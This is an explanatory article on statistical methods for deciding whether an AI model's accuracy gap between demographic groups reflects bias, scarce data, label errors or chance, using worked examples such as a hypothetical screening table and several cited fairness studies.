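# Telling bias apart from data scarcity when model accuracy differs across groups

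## What a gap in accuracy between groups can mean

Artificial intelligence systems that score, sort or recognise people often make more mistakes about some groups than about others. The simplest measure of this is the accuracy gap, which is the difference between two groups in the share of cases a system gets right. A gap can arise because the system handles one group wrongly, or from a shortage of data, real differences between the groups, or mistakes in the test. Each cause calls for a different remedy. For example, more training data will not fix a mistranslated exam question, and a better model will not help if the gap arose by chance from which fifty people the testers picked.

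Evaluators find these gaps through disaggregated evaluation, measuring and reporting a system's performance separately for each group. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows why overall accuracy can mislead. If 90 of 100 test cases come from one group and 10 from another, a system that is right about everyone in the larger group and wrong about everyone in the smaller one still scores 90% overall. Disaggregated evaluation has precedents outside computing. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, requires separate clinical trial results by race, gender and age. In AI, the best-known case is the Gender Shades study, which found that three commercial programs for classifying faces by gender made more errors on women with darker skin than on women overall or on darker-skinned people overall.

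Developers publish little about performance differences between groups when they release general-purpose models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored the completeness of this reporting from 0 to 3, where 1 means a vague mention. The eleven models in its sample from the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.82.

Even a well-reported gap can have more than one possible cause. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face recognition systems, the systems failed to match two photographs of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people. The institute's report noted that the reason might be the time between the two photographs, which differed between the groups. A careful study design can sometimes narrow the possibilities. Researchers found that five speech recognition systems made more errors on Black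 speakers than on white speakers. They had Black and white people say the same words, so they could be fairly sure that the gap came from how the systems processed sound and not from how they modelled word choice. Few evaluations are so well controlled, and Barocas and colleagues regard most of the famous ones as exploratory, meaning that they justify further study but are not conclusive evidence.

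In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examined six ways in which groups can differ, drawn as causal graphs. In none of them was a model guaranteed to perform equally well across groups, even if it made the best possible use of its inputs. One should therefore normally expect a gap when groups differ, even from an excellent model trained on plentiful data.

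### The screening table

A hypothetical model screens people for a disease and flags those it rates as likely to have it. Its developers test it on people from two groups, already knowing who has the disease.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 4,000 | 250 |
| People with the disease | 800 | 110 |
| of these, caught | 560 | 77 |
| of these, missed | 240 | 33 |
| People without the disease | 3,200 | 140 |
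| of these, false alarms | 160 | 7 |
| of these, correctly cleared | 3,040 | 133 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 84% |

Accuracy is six points lower for group B. To find out why, an evaluator needs other measures, several of which can be calculated directly from the counts. The base rate is the share of a group that has the disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. Sensitivity and specificity can differ widely. For example, a model that flagged everyone would have 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity.

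The table records only flags, so it can't be used to check calibration, which depends on scores. Most such models first give each person a score, such as a 30% risk, and the developers then choose a threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often the disease occurs, so that about 30 of every 100 people with a score of 30% turn out to have it.

Every figure in the table also comes from a sample, and another 250 people from group B would have given somewhat different counts. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. Over many repeated samples, about 95 in 100 of these ranges would contain the true value for the whole population. *meval* (2025), which describes a statistical toolbox for comparing groups, explains that the interval reflects specifically the uncertainty from using a small sample in place of the population.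 The interval does not widen to account for wrong diagnoses in the test records or a badly drawn sample.

### Scarce test data and scarce training data

When a group is small, chance may well explain a gap in accuracy. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems under vendors' control, includes a category of 42 test cases with unknown gender. The base system's sensitivity for this group was 66.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 88%. The published rates imply that only 18 of the 42 cases were actually positive and that the system caught 12 of them. Catching one more or one fewer would have changed the sensitivity by over five percentage points.

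A small sample can hide a real gap as easily as it can produce a false one. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) simulated groups of different sizes with the same built-in gap and counted how often its statistical test confirmed the gap. The test confirmed it in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 cases and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling a group "unresolved" rather than equal when the test finds no gap.

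A gap in accuracy can also come from a shortage of training data. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) trained a model to predict book ratings from the text of reviews. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. The confidence interval for the difference was well above zero, so chance in the test sample was unlikely to explain it. The researchers' estimates suggested that collecting more reviews for the less represented gender might remove the difference entirely.

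"Data scarcity" can mean too few test cases from a group or too few training cases. With too few test cases, the gap is uncertain, and the model may be just as good for that group or far worse than it looks. With too few training cases, the gap is real, and members of the group bear the extra errors. Adding test cases makes the measurement more precise without changing the model, while adding training cases changes the model itself. *Fairness Theatre*, for example, computes its intervals with the trained system held fixed, so they account for chance variation in the test sample but not for how the system might have turned out with other training data.

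Small groups are often short of both training and test data, since developers commonly draw the two sets from the same collection. Gender Shades found that darker-skinned women made up 7.4% of one standard face dataset and 4.4% of another. That was too few for its purpose, so it measured the gap on a new set of parliamentary portraits from three African and three European countries. But no test set can show by itself whether a lack of training data caused the gap.

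### Base rates, noise and model misfit

Groups can also differ in how common the outcome is. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examines a model that looks for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The researchers used an algorithm to find subgroups with unusual results instead of relying only on recorded traits. Across these subgroups, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%, and the base rate, or share of patients with the condition, ranged from 8% to 61%. If a model identifies healthy patients more reliably than sick ones, its accuracy is lower in groups with more sick patients, even when its sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group. The researchers grant that base rates may explain part of the spread, but they cannot explain all of it, because in one subgroup the model flagged nearly everyone, sick or healthy, with a sensitivity of 98.4%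 and a specificity of 1.7%.

Some outcomes are harder to predict in one group than in another. Irreducible noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the information it has. Chen and colleagues studied it in US census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Using a method that compares each person with the most similar others, they estimated the unavoidable error at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. If that is right, a model restricted to the same variables can equalise the errors only by predicting worse than it could for some people. Better information, such as finer job categories for managers, might help. The estimate is rough, though, because another method in the same paper gave much lower ranges that overlapped for men and women.

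Model misfit is the error that remains because the model cannot represent the true pattern, however many cases it learns from. For example, a straight line can follow a curve closely over a short stretch. If most of one group falls within that stretch and most of another falls outside it, the model will be less accurate for the second group. A single rule for everyone can also be less accurate for some groups when the same inputs predict different outcomes in different groups. Pfohl and colleagues used a US census survey to predict who had public health insurance, once with race and ethnicity among the inputs and once without. Including them improved the predictions for nearly every racial and ethnic group, which suggests that the single rule had fit few of them well.

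Chen and colleagues proved that noise, misfit and a third quantity, variance, add up to the whole expected difference in error. Variance is the error that comes from predictions changing with the particular training sample, and it is the usual route by which training scarcity does harm. Writing N for noise, M for misfit and V for variance, the expected gap between groups A and B is

gap = |(N_A − N_B) + (M_A − M_B) + (V_A − V_B)|

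Because the differences are added together, one gap can have several causes. In the census data, noise seemed to differ between men and women, but increasing the training cases from 1,000 to 10,000 still cut the gap in missed high earners by 40%. The differences can also cancel out. Two groups may show equal accuracy because one has noisier outcomes and the model fits the other badly, so equal accuracy is only weak evidence that there is no problem.

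### Wrong labels and faulty test items

These explanations assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. Label bias is present when the records misstate the true outcome more, or in a different direction, for one group. The standard example is a system that American health providers used to choose patients for extra care. As Barocas and colleagues recount, Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues showed that it gave different risk scores to Black and white patients in comparable health, so fewer Black patients received the extra care. The system used predicted cost of care to estimate illness, but less had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Such a system can look equally accurate for both groups when it is checked against recorded costs. Label bias can therefore hide a gap as well as create one, and a larger sample with the same wrong labels makes the estimates more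 precise without removing the bias.

A model's results for different groups can also depend on the labels used to set its threshold. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) reports an experiment on classifying breast density in mammograms, in which the researchers deliberately mislabelled cases from one subgroup. The subgroups' results differed notably depending on whether the researchers set the threshold using correctly labelled cases.

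Faults in the test questions are easier to demonstrate, because researchers can correct the questions and run the test again. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* with 250 school mathematics problems professionally translated into ten languages. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. The scoring program had misread French number formats, in which "2.000" means two thousand, and correcting this raised the French score by 10 points. Some questions were also ambiguous or wrongly translated (one German version had lost the "not" from a question about girls who were not in the scouts), and repairing them raised the French score by another 8.4 points. The same repairs raised the English score by 2 points, leaving a gap of 1.2 points, or three questions.

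Some gaps remained after the repairs. GPT OSS 20B, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 22 points lower in Swahili than in English on the original test, and 18.4 points lower on the corrected one. Other translated benchmarks contain errors too. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examined machine translations of five well-known benchmarks and linked translation errors to accuracy drops of about 6 to 8 points on the affected items, after controlling for whether the models could solve the English originals. In one French item, a question about what is morally wrong had become a question about what is false.

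### Three senses of "bias"

In everyday speech, a biased system is an unfair one. Some researchers infer unfairness directly from a gap in accuracy. *One Size Fits None* (2025), a study of medical prediction, says that a system can be considered unfair if it is meant to serve all groups equally well but performs substantially better for some than for others. Chen and colleagues also treat the differences they study as discriminatory, but they say that this is an assumption and that it does not suit every field.

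A narrower sense of "bias" concerns prediction. In the 1960s the psychologist T. Anne Cleary called a test biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for members of a group. Anyone who has the outcomes can check for such errors without first deciding what is fair. Cleary saw, however, that the word would suggest unfairness, especially when the predictions were too low.

Statisticians use "bias" differently, to mean how far a model's typical prediction, over many possible training samples, is from the best possible prediction. "Model misfit" means the same thing without the moral overtone. The shared word causes confusion, and *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) warns readers that "bias" in "label bias" connotes discrimination and is unrelated to the statistical term.

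A model can be biased in one sense but not in another. The health-care system could have predicted costs as well as anyone could, with no misfit, and still have treated Black patients unfairly. Scarce training data, which people often offer as the innocent alternative to bias, can make predictions consistently too low for a small group. Bias and scarce data are mutually exclusive explanations only when the shortage is in the test set.

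### The order of the checks

Psychometricians, who study mental and educational tests, faced these questions first because colleges and employers were already using test scores to choose applicants when the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in both admissions and hiring. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) point out in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that testing is closely related to machine learning, since adding up the marks for each question is a simple linear model with the questions as its inputs. Cleary compared students' predicted college grades with their real ones. Robert Thorndike objected in the 1970s that such comparisons assumed the grades themselves were unbiased, and he and others raised the problem of unequal base rates. From 1968 researchers also looked for individual questions that were unusually hard for one group. The search for a single fairness statistic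 stalled after 1976 because researchers could not agree on one, but many of the separate checks remained in use.

An evaluator does best to check first whether the gap could be due to chance, since another sample might erase it. This check needs special care when groups are small or numerous. Base rates come next, because the evaluator already has the counts needed to examine them. The evaluator can then ask whether the same score predicts the same outcome in each group, and whether errors in the scores, the sample or the recorded outcomes have distorted the answer. After that, the test items need checking one by one. Estimating how much more training data would help comes late, because it usually requires retraining the model many times and because faulty labels or questions would spoil the estimate. Judging whether the gap is unfair, and deciding what to do if the evidence stays weak, depends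 on all of these results and also on values that the results can't provide.

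## Testing whether a gap is larger than chance

The screening model's accuracy was six points lower for group B than for group A. Samples would usually show some gap even if the model were equally accurate for the two full populations. A significance test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true gap.

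### One gap between two groups

The standard error (SE) of a gap is roughly how far the gap in a sample typically falls from the gap in the whole population. For two separate samples, with p for a group's accuracy and n for its number of test cases, the formula is

SE = √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

For the screening table, the standard error is √(0.90 × 0.10/4,000 + 0.84 × 0.16/250), or about 2.4 percentage points. The 95% interval is the observed gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.4 to 10.6 points. This interval excludes zero, so the evaluator can reject the hypothesis of equal accuracy at the usual 5% level. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large in either direction if the true gap were zero, is about 0.01.

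Many textbooks instead pool the two groups to estimate the standard error, because the null hypothesis is that the model is equally accurate on both. Here the pooled standard error is 2.0 points and the p-value is about 0.003. Both tests lead to the same conclusion in this example, but they can disagree in closer cases, so evaluators should choose one before they see the results.

The interval is wide almost entirely because group B is small. Testing 16,000 people from group A instead of 4,000 would narrow it by less than a tenth of a point on each side. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010), in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, point out that the effective sample size in such a comparison is the harmonic mean of the two group sizes, which is much closer to the smaller one. For groups of 4,000 and 250, the harmonic mean is about 470, so the table's 4,250 cases give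 roughly the same precision as 470 from each group would.

Checking whether the two groups' separate intervals overlap is a common shortcut that can miss real gaps. Suppose the model had been right about 213 people in group B instead of 210. The separate intervals would have overlapped, at 89.1% to 90.9% for group A and 80.8% to 89.6% for group B. Yet the interval for the gap would have run from 0.3 to 9.3 points, still above zero.

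All this assumes that the evaluator chose the two groups in advance. Someone who looks through twenty groups and tests only the worst will find "significant" gaps far too often.

### Bootstrap and permutation tests

The formula works for proportions, such as accuracy or sensitivity, in reasonably large samples. Simulations in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) show that similar normal-curve methods can fail in small subgroups. Those simulations tested a different quantity, the gap between two models' performance, and the stated error rates became more reliable at around 200 cases. Group B has 250 cases, but only 110 of them count towards sensitivity.

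Other measures have no simple or well-known formula, but the bootstrap can give an interval for almost any of them. The evaluator draws 4,000 people at random from the group A sample and 250 from the group B sample, putting each person back after the draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute the gap, repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

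The bootstrap is especially useful for measures with several uncertain parts. One such measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), which compares demographic groups in the output of hate-speech classifiers, recommends bootstrap intervals for Cohen's d because both the difference and the standard deviation are unstable when one group is small. However, the bootstrap only reuses values already in the sample. If a model is right about all four members of a group, every resample also gives 100% accuracy, and the interval has zero width.

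A permutation test checks only whether group membership is related to the errors. The evaluator leaves the results unchanged, then repeatedly shuffles the group labels and recomputes the gap. The model made 440 mistakes on the screening test, 40 of them in group B. If the labels were irrelevant, group B would have an average of 26 mistakes, and fewer than one shuffle in a hundred would give it 40 or more. The test doesn't assume that the data follow a particular distribution, but it gives a p-value without a confidence interval.

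The evaluator should shuffle group labels in a way that fits the measure being tested. For a gap in sensitivity, this means shuffling only among people who have the disease, since otherwise a difference in base rates would affect the comparison. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) shuffle within each outcome for this reason in *KAISEN*, a study of procedures for auditing clinical risk models. Other tests can detect some gaps more often than a permutation test does. *FairTree* (2026) simulated two groups whose average prediction errors differed by known amounts, with samples of 100 to 1,000. The permutation test detected the differences less often than a fluctuation test, which checks whether errors drift systematically when the cases are sorted by a characteristic.

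### Repeated and matched cases

The two-proportion formula treats group B's 250 results as independent draws. Suppose they came from five scans of each of 50 patients. If the model misreads one of a patient's scans, it will probably misread others, so a fifth scan of the same person adds less information than a first scan of someone new. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person.

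With five scans per person and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 250 scans provide about as much information as 83 independent ones. If group A still has one scan per person, the standard error of the gap rises from 2.4 to 4.0 points. The interval then runs from about −2 to 14, so the gap is no longer clearly larger than chance.

When a patient contributes several scans, the evaluator can resample whole patients in the bootstrap, keeping each patient's scans together, or shuffle group labels among patients in a permutation test. The same applies to cases that share a hospital, an interviewer or a question template. The number of independent sources then matters more than the number of cases. If all of group B's cases came from one hospital and all of group A's from another, no calculation could separate the effect of the group from that of the hospital.

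Matched cases can make a comparison more precise. When a language model answers the same mathematics problems in English and in French, the evaluator can compare the results problem by problem. Only the problems it solves in one language but not the other provide evidence about a gap. If the languages were equally easy, the model would solve about half of these only in English and the other half only in French. McNemar's test checks whether the actual split is more uneven than chance would plausibly produce.

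After the repairs described earlier, GPT-5 solved three more of the 250 problems in English than in French. Even if those three were the only problems on which the results differed, a split that one-sided would occur by chance a quarter of the time. The original gap of 44 problems was much too large to be due to chance, but it came mostly from the faulty scoring and questions, so its small p-value was not evidence that the model was worse at mathematics in French.

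### How many cases a comparison needs

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a true gap of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If the true gap between groups A and B is 6 points, a study the size of the screening test has a power of about 72%, so it would miss the gap more than one time in four. If group A stays the same size, an evaluator would need about 310 cases from group B for 80% power. Halving the true gap to 3 points roughly quadruples that requirement, to about 1,230 cases.

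An evaluator who can't collect more cases can instead calculate the smallest gap that the sample would detect with 80% power. With 250 cases in group B, this minimum detectable gap is about 6.7 points for accuracy. Sensitivity is measured only on people with the disease, and group B has 110 of them, so its sensitivity would have to be about 14 points below group A's to be detected with the same power.

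The minimum detectable gap partly determines which disparities an audit finds. Roy and colleagues built artificial data for 16 diseases and 15 patient characteristics and counted how often each characteristic produced a significant gap in error rates. The count had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap. When they divided each gap by its minimum detectable size, the correlation rose to 0.78. An audit that lists only significant gaps will therefore tend to miss large gaps in groups with few informative cases.

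For very small groups, a test may be unable to detect any gap. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a group's results must be to reach significance at each group size. For example, if a model turns down half of all applicants, four applicants from one group would all be turned down by chance one time in 16, so even that result would not be significant at the usual 5% level. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends reporting each group's count and minimum detectable gap alongside its interval. It also notes that a looser significance level protects small groups better but produces more false alarms.

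Evaluators can instead choose a sample size that gives the precision they want. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) covers models that, like the screening model, classify people with a threshold. The standard formula requires about 320 people with the disease to estimate a sensitivity of about 70% to within 5 percentage points. At group B's base rate of 44%, the developers would have to test about 730 people from that group alone.

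*A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (2025) also extends sample-size planning to the data used to build a model. Its example uses a breast cancer dataset in which 26% of the women are premenopausal. With 920 participants, the expected average error in predicted risk is 0.032 for premenopausal women and 0.027 for postmenopausal women. These figures describe how predictions would vary with the training sample, so they can't replace a sample-size calculation for the test set.

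Published evaluations still sometimes give subgroup results without intervals. *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn's disease* (2026) describes a model that predicts which patients will not respond to the drug infliximab. Its subgroup table gives an accuracy of 100% for the four patients aged 40 or over, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 40% to 100%. The model identified 10 of the 19 men who did not respond and 4 of the 6 women, a gap in sensitivity of 14 points with a margin of error of roughly 44 points either way. The researchers warn that the groups are too small for conclusions about fairness, but the table doesn't show how uncertain each figure is.

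### When a test finds no gap

A non-significant result does not show that the groups are equal, though people often report it as if it did. Roy and colleagues list three possible reasons an audit might find no disparity: there is none, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test. The result looks the same in all three cases.

In the screening table, for example, the model caught exactly 70% of the people with the disease in each group, so no test could find a difference in sensitivity. But the standard error of the difference is 4.7 points, and the 95% interval extends about 9 points in either direction. The model might really miss nine more of every hundred sick people in group B than in group A, or nine fewer.

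To show that two groups are similar enough, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference that would be acceptable in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, and the evaluator has to reject it to conclude that the groups are similar enough. The usual method runs two one-sided tests, one for each direction, at the 5% level. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

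With a margin of 5 points, sensitivity fails the test because its 90% interval extends 7.7 points each way. Specificity, which is also identical in the two groups, at 95%, passes because its interval extends only about 3 points each way. The interval is narrower because shares near 100% vary less from sample to sample, and because group B has more healthy people than sick ones.

Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. Even if the two sensitivities came out exactly equal again, group B would need about 320 people with the disease for the interval to fit within the margin. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true sensitivities are equal, a study would need about 1,440 people with the disease in each group. A wider margin would reduce these numbers, but the evaluator should base the margin on the harm that extra missed cases would do, and set it before seeing the data, because almost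 any result can pass if the margin is chosen afterwards.

### The single-group validity dispute

In the 1970s, psychologists argued over a pattern in employment testing that came largely from comparing whether each group's results were statistically significant. They call a test valid for a job if its scores correlate with later performance, often measured by supervisors' ratings. When researchers calculated these correlations separately by race, many tests had a significant correlation among white workers but not among black workers. This became known as single-group validity. If it was real, employers were judging black applicants by scores that did not predict how well they would work.

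Early findings seemed to support separate treatment. O'Leary, Farr and Bartlett (1970), in *Ethnic Group Membership as a Moderator of Job Performance*, sorted their results by whether the groups differed in test scores, job performance and validity. Employers had traditionally assumed no difference in any of these, but that case was uncommon.

In 1973 Schmidt, Berner and Hunter offered a simpler explanation for single-group validity. The samples of black workers were usually smaller, so a test that was equally valid for both groups would reach significance more often among white workers. They argued that the apparent racial differences were about what chance would produce with such samples.

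This effect can be strong at typical sample sizes. *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*, a chapter of a 1989 US National Research Council report, analyses 72 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US government used to refer people to jobs. The studies averaged 87 black workers and 166 non-minority workers. With 166 people, a correlation of about 0.15 is significant at the 5% level, but with 87 people it must reach about 0.21. If the true correlation were 0.19 in both groups, about 40% of studies of this size would find the test valid only for the non-minority workers, and about 13% would find it valid only for the black workers.

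Many studies were even smaller. Aguinis and colleagues cite a review of 406 validity studies published between 1954 and 1969, in which the median sample was 68 people. A study of that size would detect a true correlation of 0.19 only about a third of the time.

The remedy is to test the difference itself and never to compare two separate significance results. A correlation of 0.25 among 166 workers is significant and one of 0.12 among 87 workers is not, but the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.3. AI developers can make the same mistake after a model update that raises accuracy by 3 points in both groups. Tests on fresh samples of 4,000 and 250 people will probably find a significant improvement only for the larger group, which could lead developers to report wrongly that the update "helped group A but not group B."

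Single-group validity strictly means that the true correlation is exactly zero in one group but not in the other. Roth, Le and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Validity for Cognitive Ability Tests in Employment and Educational Settings*, report that later writers dismissed the idea as logically impossible or treated it as a rare special case. Researchers then focused on differential validity, the broader claim that the correlations differ by some amount.

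Raymond Katzell and Frank Dyer revived that claim in 1977. They reported significant differences between the correlations in many more samples than expected by chance, though they warned that low statistical power and methodological problems made the evidence hard to interpret. Critics replied that the differences had no consistent direction, since the correlation was larger for black workers in 26 instances and for white workers in 25. Virginia Boehm found differential validity in only about 8% of 297 instances.

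John Hunter and Frank Schmidt also objected that Katzell and Dyer had included only studies in which at least one of the two correlations was significant. A correlation is more likely to be significant when chance has inflated it, and chance has usually not inflated the other group's correlation too, so the selected pairs differ more than typical pairs do. Schmidt and Hunter later estimated the resulting false-alarm rate at about double the nominal 5%. If that is right, Boehm's 8% is no more than chance would produce. Katzell and Dyer replied in *On differential validity and bias* (1978) that it was premature to dismiss the issue.

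In a set of 72 studies comparing black and non-minority workers, only 2 found a significant difference in the slope of the line relating test scores to job performance, when chance alone would produce three or four. Taken together, however, the studies did show a difference. The slope was steeper for non-minority workers in 47 studies and for black workers in 25, and the average of the 72 test statistics was significantly above zero. The average correlations were 0.19 for non-minority workers and 0.12 for black workers. Counting significant results would miss the difference in these data because it was too small for studies of that size to detect one at a time.

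Even a large collection of studies can miss bias if the measure is insensitive to it. *Biased test items and differential validity* modeled a test profoundly biased against one of two equally able groups. The correlation between test scores and performance differed only slightly between the groups, and the chance of detecting the difference was close to the false-alarm rate, even with the pooling method that Hunter and his colleagues had used in 1979. A real difference in correlations may also come from something other than the test. Roth and colleagues think that much of it may arise because researchers see the performance only of people who scored well enough to be hired.

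## Measuring performance in small groups and across many groups

When an evaluation covers many groups, chance alone can produce a large gap between the best and worst scores. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time for each of ten groups, and its developers test it on 100 people from each. The standard error of each group's accuracy is √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or about 3.6 percentage points. The best and worst of ten such scores are on average 3.1 standard errors apart, so the developers should expect a gap of about 11 points even though the model is equally accurate for every group. With fifty groups of 100, the expected gap is about 16 points.

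An ordinary two-group test would give a p-value of about 0.03 for an 11-point gap between two groups of this size. The test is misleading here because it assumes the evaluator picked the two groups before seeing the scores.

Some audits flag any gap above a fixed threshold, such as 10 points, without testing whether it could be due to chance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* tried this on US census data and on records of criminal defendants, comparing how often a model gave each group a favourable prediction. The threshold flagged small groups whose results were too uncertain to support a conclusion, and it missed modest gaps in large groups that were clearly not due to chance. For one small group, the verdict changed in about half of 20 random splits of the data. The paper calculates that if a model turns down 90% of all applicants, a group whose members are all turned down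 must have at least 35 members for its disadvantage to be statistically significant.

### Why summary measures exaggerate disparity

When there are many groups, developers often reduce the results to one number, such as the range or the variance of the groups' accuracies. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six such measures and found that all of them overestimate the true disparity on average. Each group's score is its true accuracy plus a sampling error, and the errors spread the scores further apart. For the variance, the size of the effect is known exactly:

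expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

In the example of ten equal groups, the true variance is zero, but the observed variance would average about 12.8 squared points, a standard deviation of 3.6 points.

The inflation can also distort comparisons between characteristics. If developers divide the same test set into 15 age groups and then into 40 languages, the language groups are smaller and their scores are noisier. Language will then seem to matter more than age even if the true spread is the same for both.

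The correction subtracts the average squared standard error from the observed variance and sets negative results to zero. The statistician William Cochran introduced this formula in 1954 for a different purpose. Bootstrap confidence intervals need a further correction, because resampling adds a second round of sampling error to scores that already contain it. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much from each bootstrap result. They simulated 100 groups of 50 cases and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true variance.

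| True accuracies | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all groups | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Different | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

Without the double correction, every simulated audit of a model that performed equally well across groups would have reported a disparity. The researchers also trained a model to predict income from census data, where one of the eight age groups made up only 0.1% of the test set. The uncorrected intervals suggested that sensitivity varied by age and by race. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so the data were compatible with no variation but didn't show that there was none.

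*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes another summary, the "significant excess". It counts only the distance between zero and the nearer end of each group's confidence interval, then averages this over all groups. In the screening table, the interval for group B's accuracy gap ran from 1.4 to 10.6 points, so the gap would count as 1.4 points instead of 6. This prevents noise from being counted as disparity, but it doesn't estimate the size of the gaps. A real 6-point gap would count as zero in a very small group, and developers could lower their score by testing fewer people. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) also bases fairness measures on hypothesis tests, but designs them to encourage developers to gather more data.

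### Correcting for many tests

An evaluator who tests twenty independent groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when no group truly differs. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps that chance at or below 5%. With twenty tests, each p-value must be below 0.0025. Group B's p-value of 0.01 would be significant if B were the only group tested, but not if it were one of twenty. The stricter level also makes real gaps harder to detect, so keeping 80% power would take nearly twice as many cases.

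The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms, so a long list of flags may contain a few. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit of 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests. They find the last p-value below its limit and flag that group and all those ranked before it. Suppose the four smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.018, and the rest are above 0.2. The limits for the first four are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the procedure flags four groups, while Bonferroni would flag only one.

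If no group truly differs, every flag is a false alarm, and the procedure gives the same protection as Bonferroni. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) includes this case in a simulation of 1,000 people divided among 26 groups, about 38 per group. The guarantee depends on valid p-values, and the paper does not claim this guarantee when it applies the procedure to two approximate screening scores.

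*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies Benjamini–Hochberg to COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants. The risk model predicted reoffending significantly more often for African-American men under 25 than for defendants overall, and less often for white women. The paper's method can flag only gaps that exceed a tolerance chosen in advance, so a trivial gap in a huge group need not be flagged. The paper also issues a "certificate of fairness" when a test finds no significant gap. This is a mistake for the reasons given earlier, since a model would earn the certificate more easily if auditors tested fewer people.

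Groups in an audit often overlap. Women over 60, for example, also count as women and as people over 60. The Bonferroni correction remains valid for overlapping groups but can be stricter than necessary. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) instead uses the bootstrap to calculate bounds that hold for all groups in a collection at once.

### Partial pooling

Corrections for multiple tests reduce false alarms, but they don't make the estimate for any small group more accurate. Partial pooling can improve these estimates by moving each group's score towards the overall average, and it moves the scores of small groups the most.

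Suppose a group of 25 cases scores about 70% when the overall average is 85%. Suppose also that the groups' true accuracies vary around that average with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 25 cases, the sampling error has a standard deviation of about 7.1 points. The weight given to the group's own score is

true variance / (true variance + sampling variance) = 3² / (3² + 7.1²) ≈ 0.15

The overall average, 85%, gets the remaining weight of 0.85, so the pooled estimate is 0.15 × 70% + 0.85 × 85%, or about 83%. If the group had 400 cases, its own score would get a weight of 0.74, and the estimate would be about 74%.

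The large adjustment makes sense if the assumptions are right. A true accuracy of 70% would be five standard deviations below average, so an unlucky sample is a much more likely explanation for the low score. Among ten groups of 25, the lowest-scoring group would get 70% or less nearly a quarter of the time.

Evaluators rarely know how much true accuracy varies across groups. They can estimate this variation by subtracting the sampling noise from the observed spread, as in Cochran's formula, but the result is unreliable when there are few groups. If the estimated variation is zero, every group receives the same pooled accuracy estimate.

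Pooling can hide a real failure in a small group. Suppose the model is right only 70% of the time for these patients, perhaps because their clinic uses an unusual scanner. Repeated tests with 25 cases each would give pooled estimates averaging about 83%. The 95% interval from the sample above would run from 77% to 88%, which excludes the true value. Pooling assumes that the group is typical of a family of groups, and that assumption fails when something unusual has gone wrong. Evaluators should report the raw score and the number of cases beside the pooled estimate, and test more people when the raw score and the pooled estimate differ widely.

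### Structured regression for intersectional groups

Groups quickly become small when they are defined by several characteristics at once. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses records of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals. One sample of 5,000 included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Combining race, age and gender produced 32 groups, 8 of which had fewer than 10 patients.

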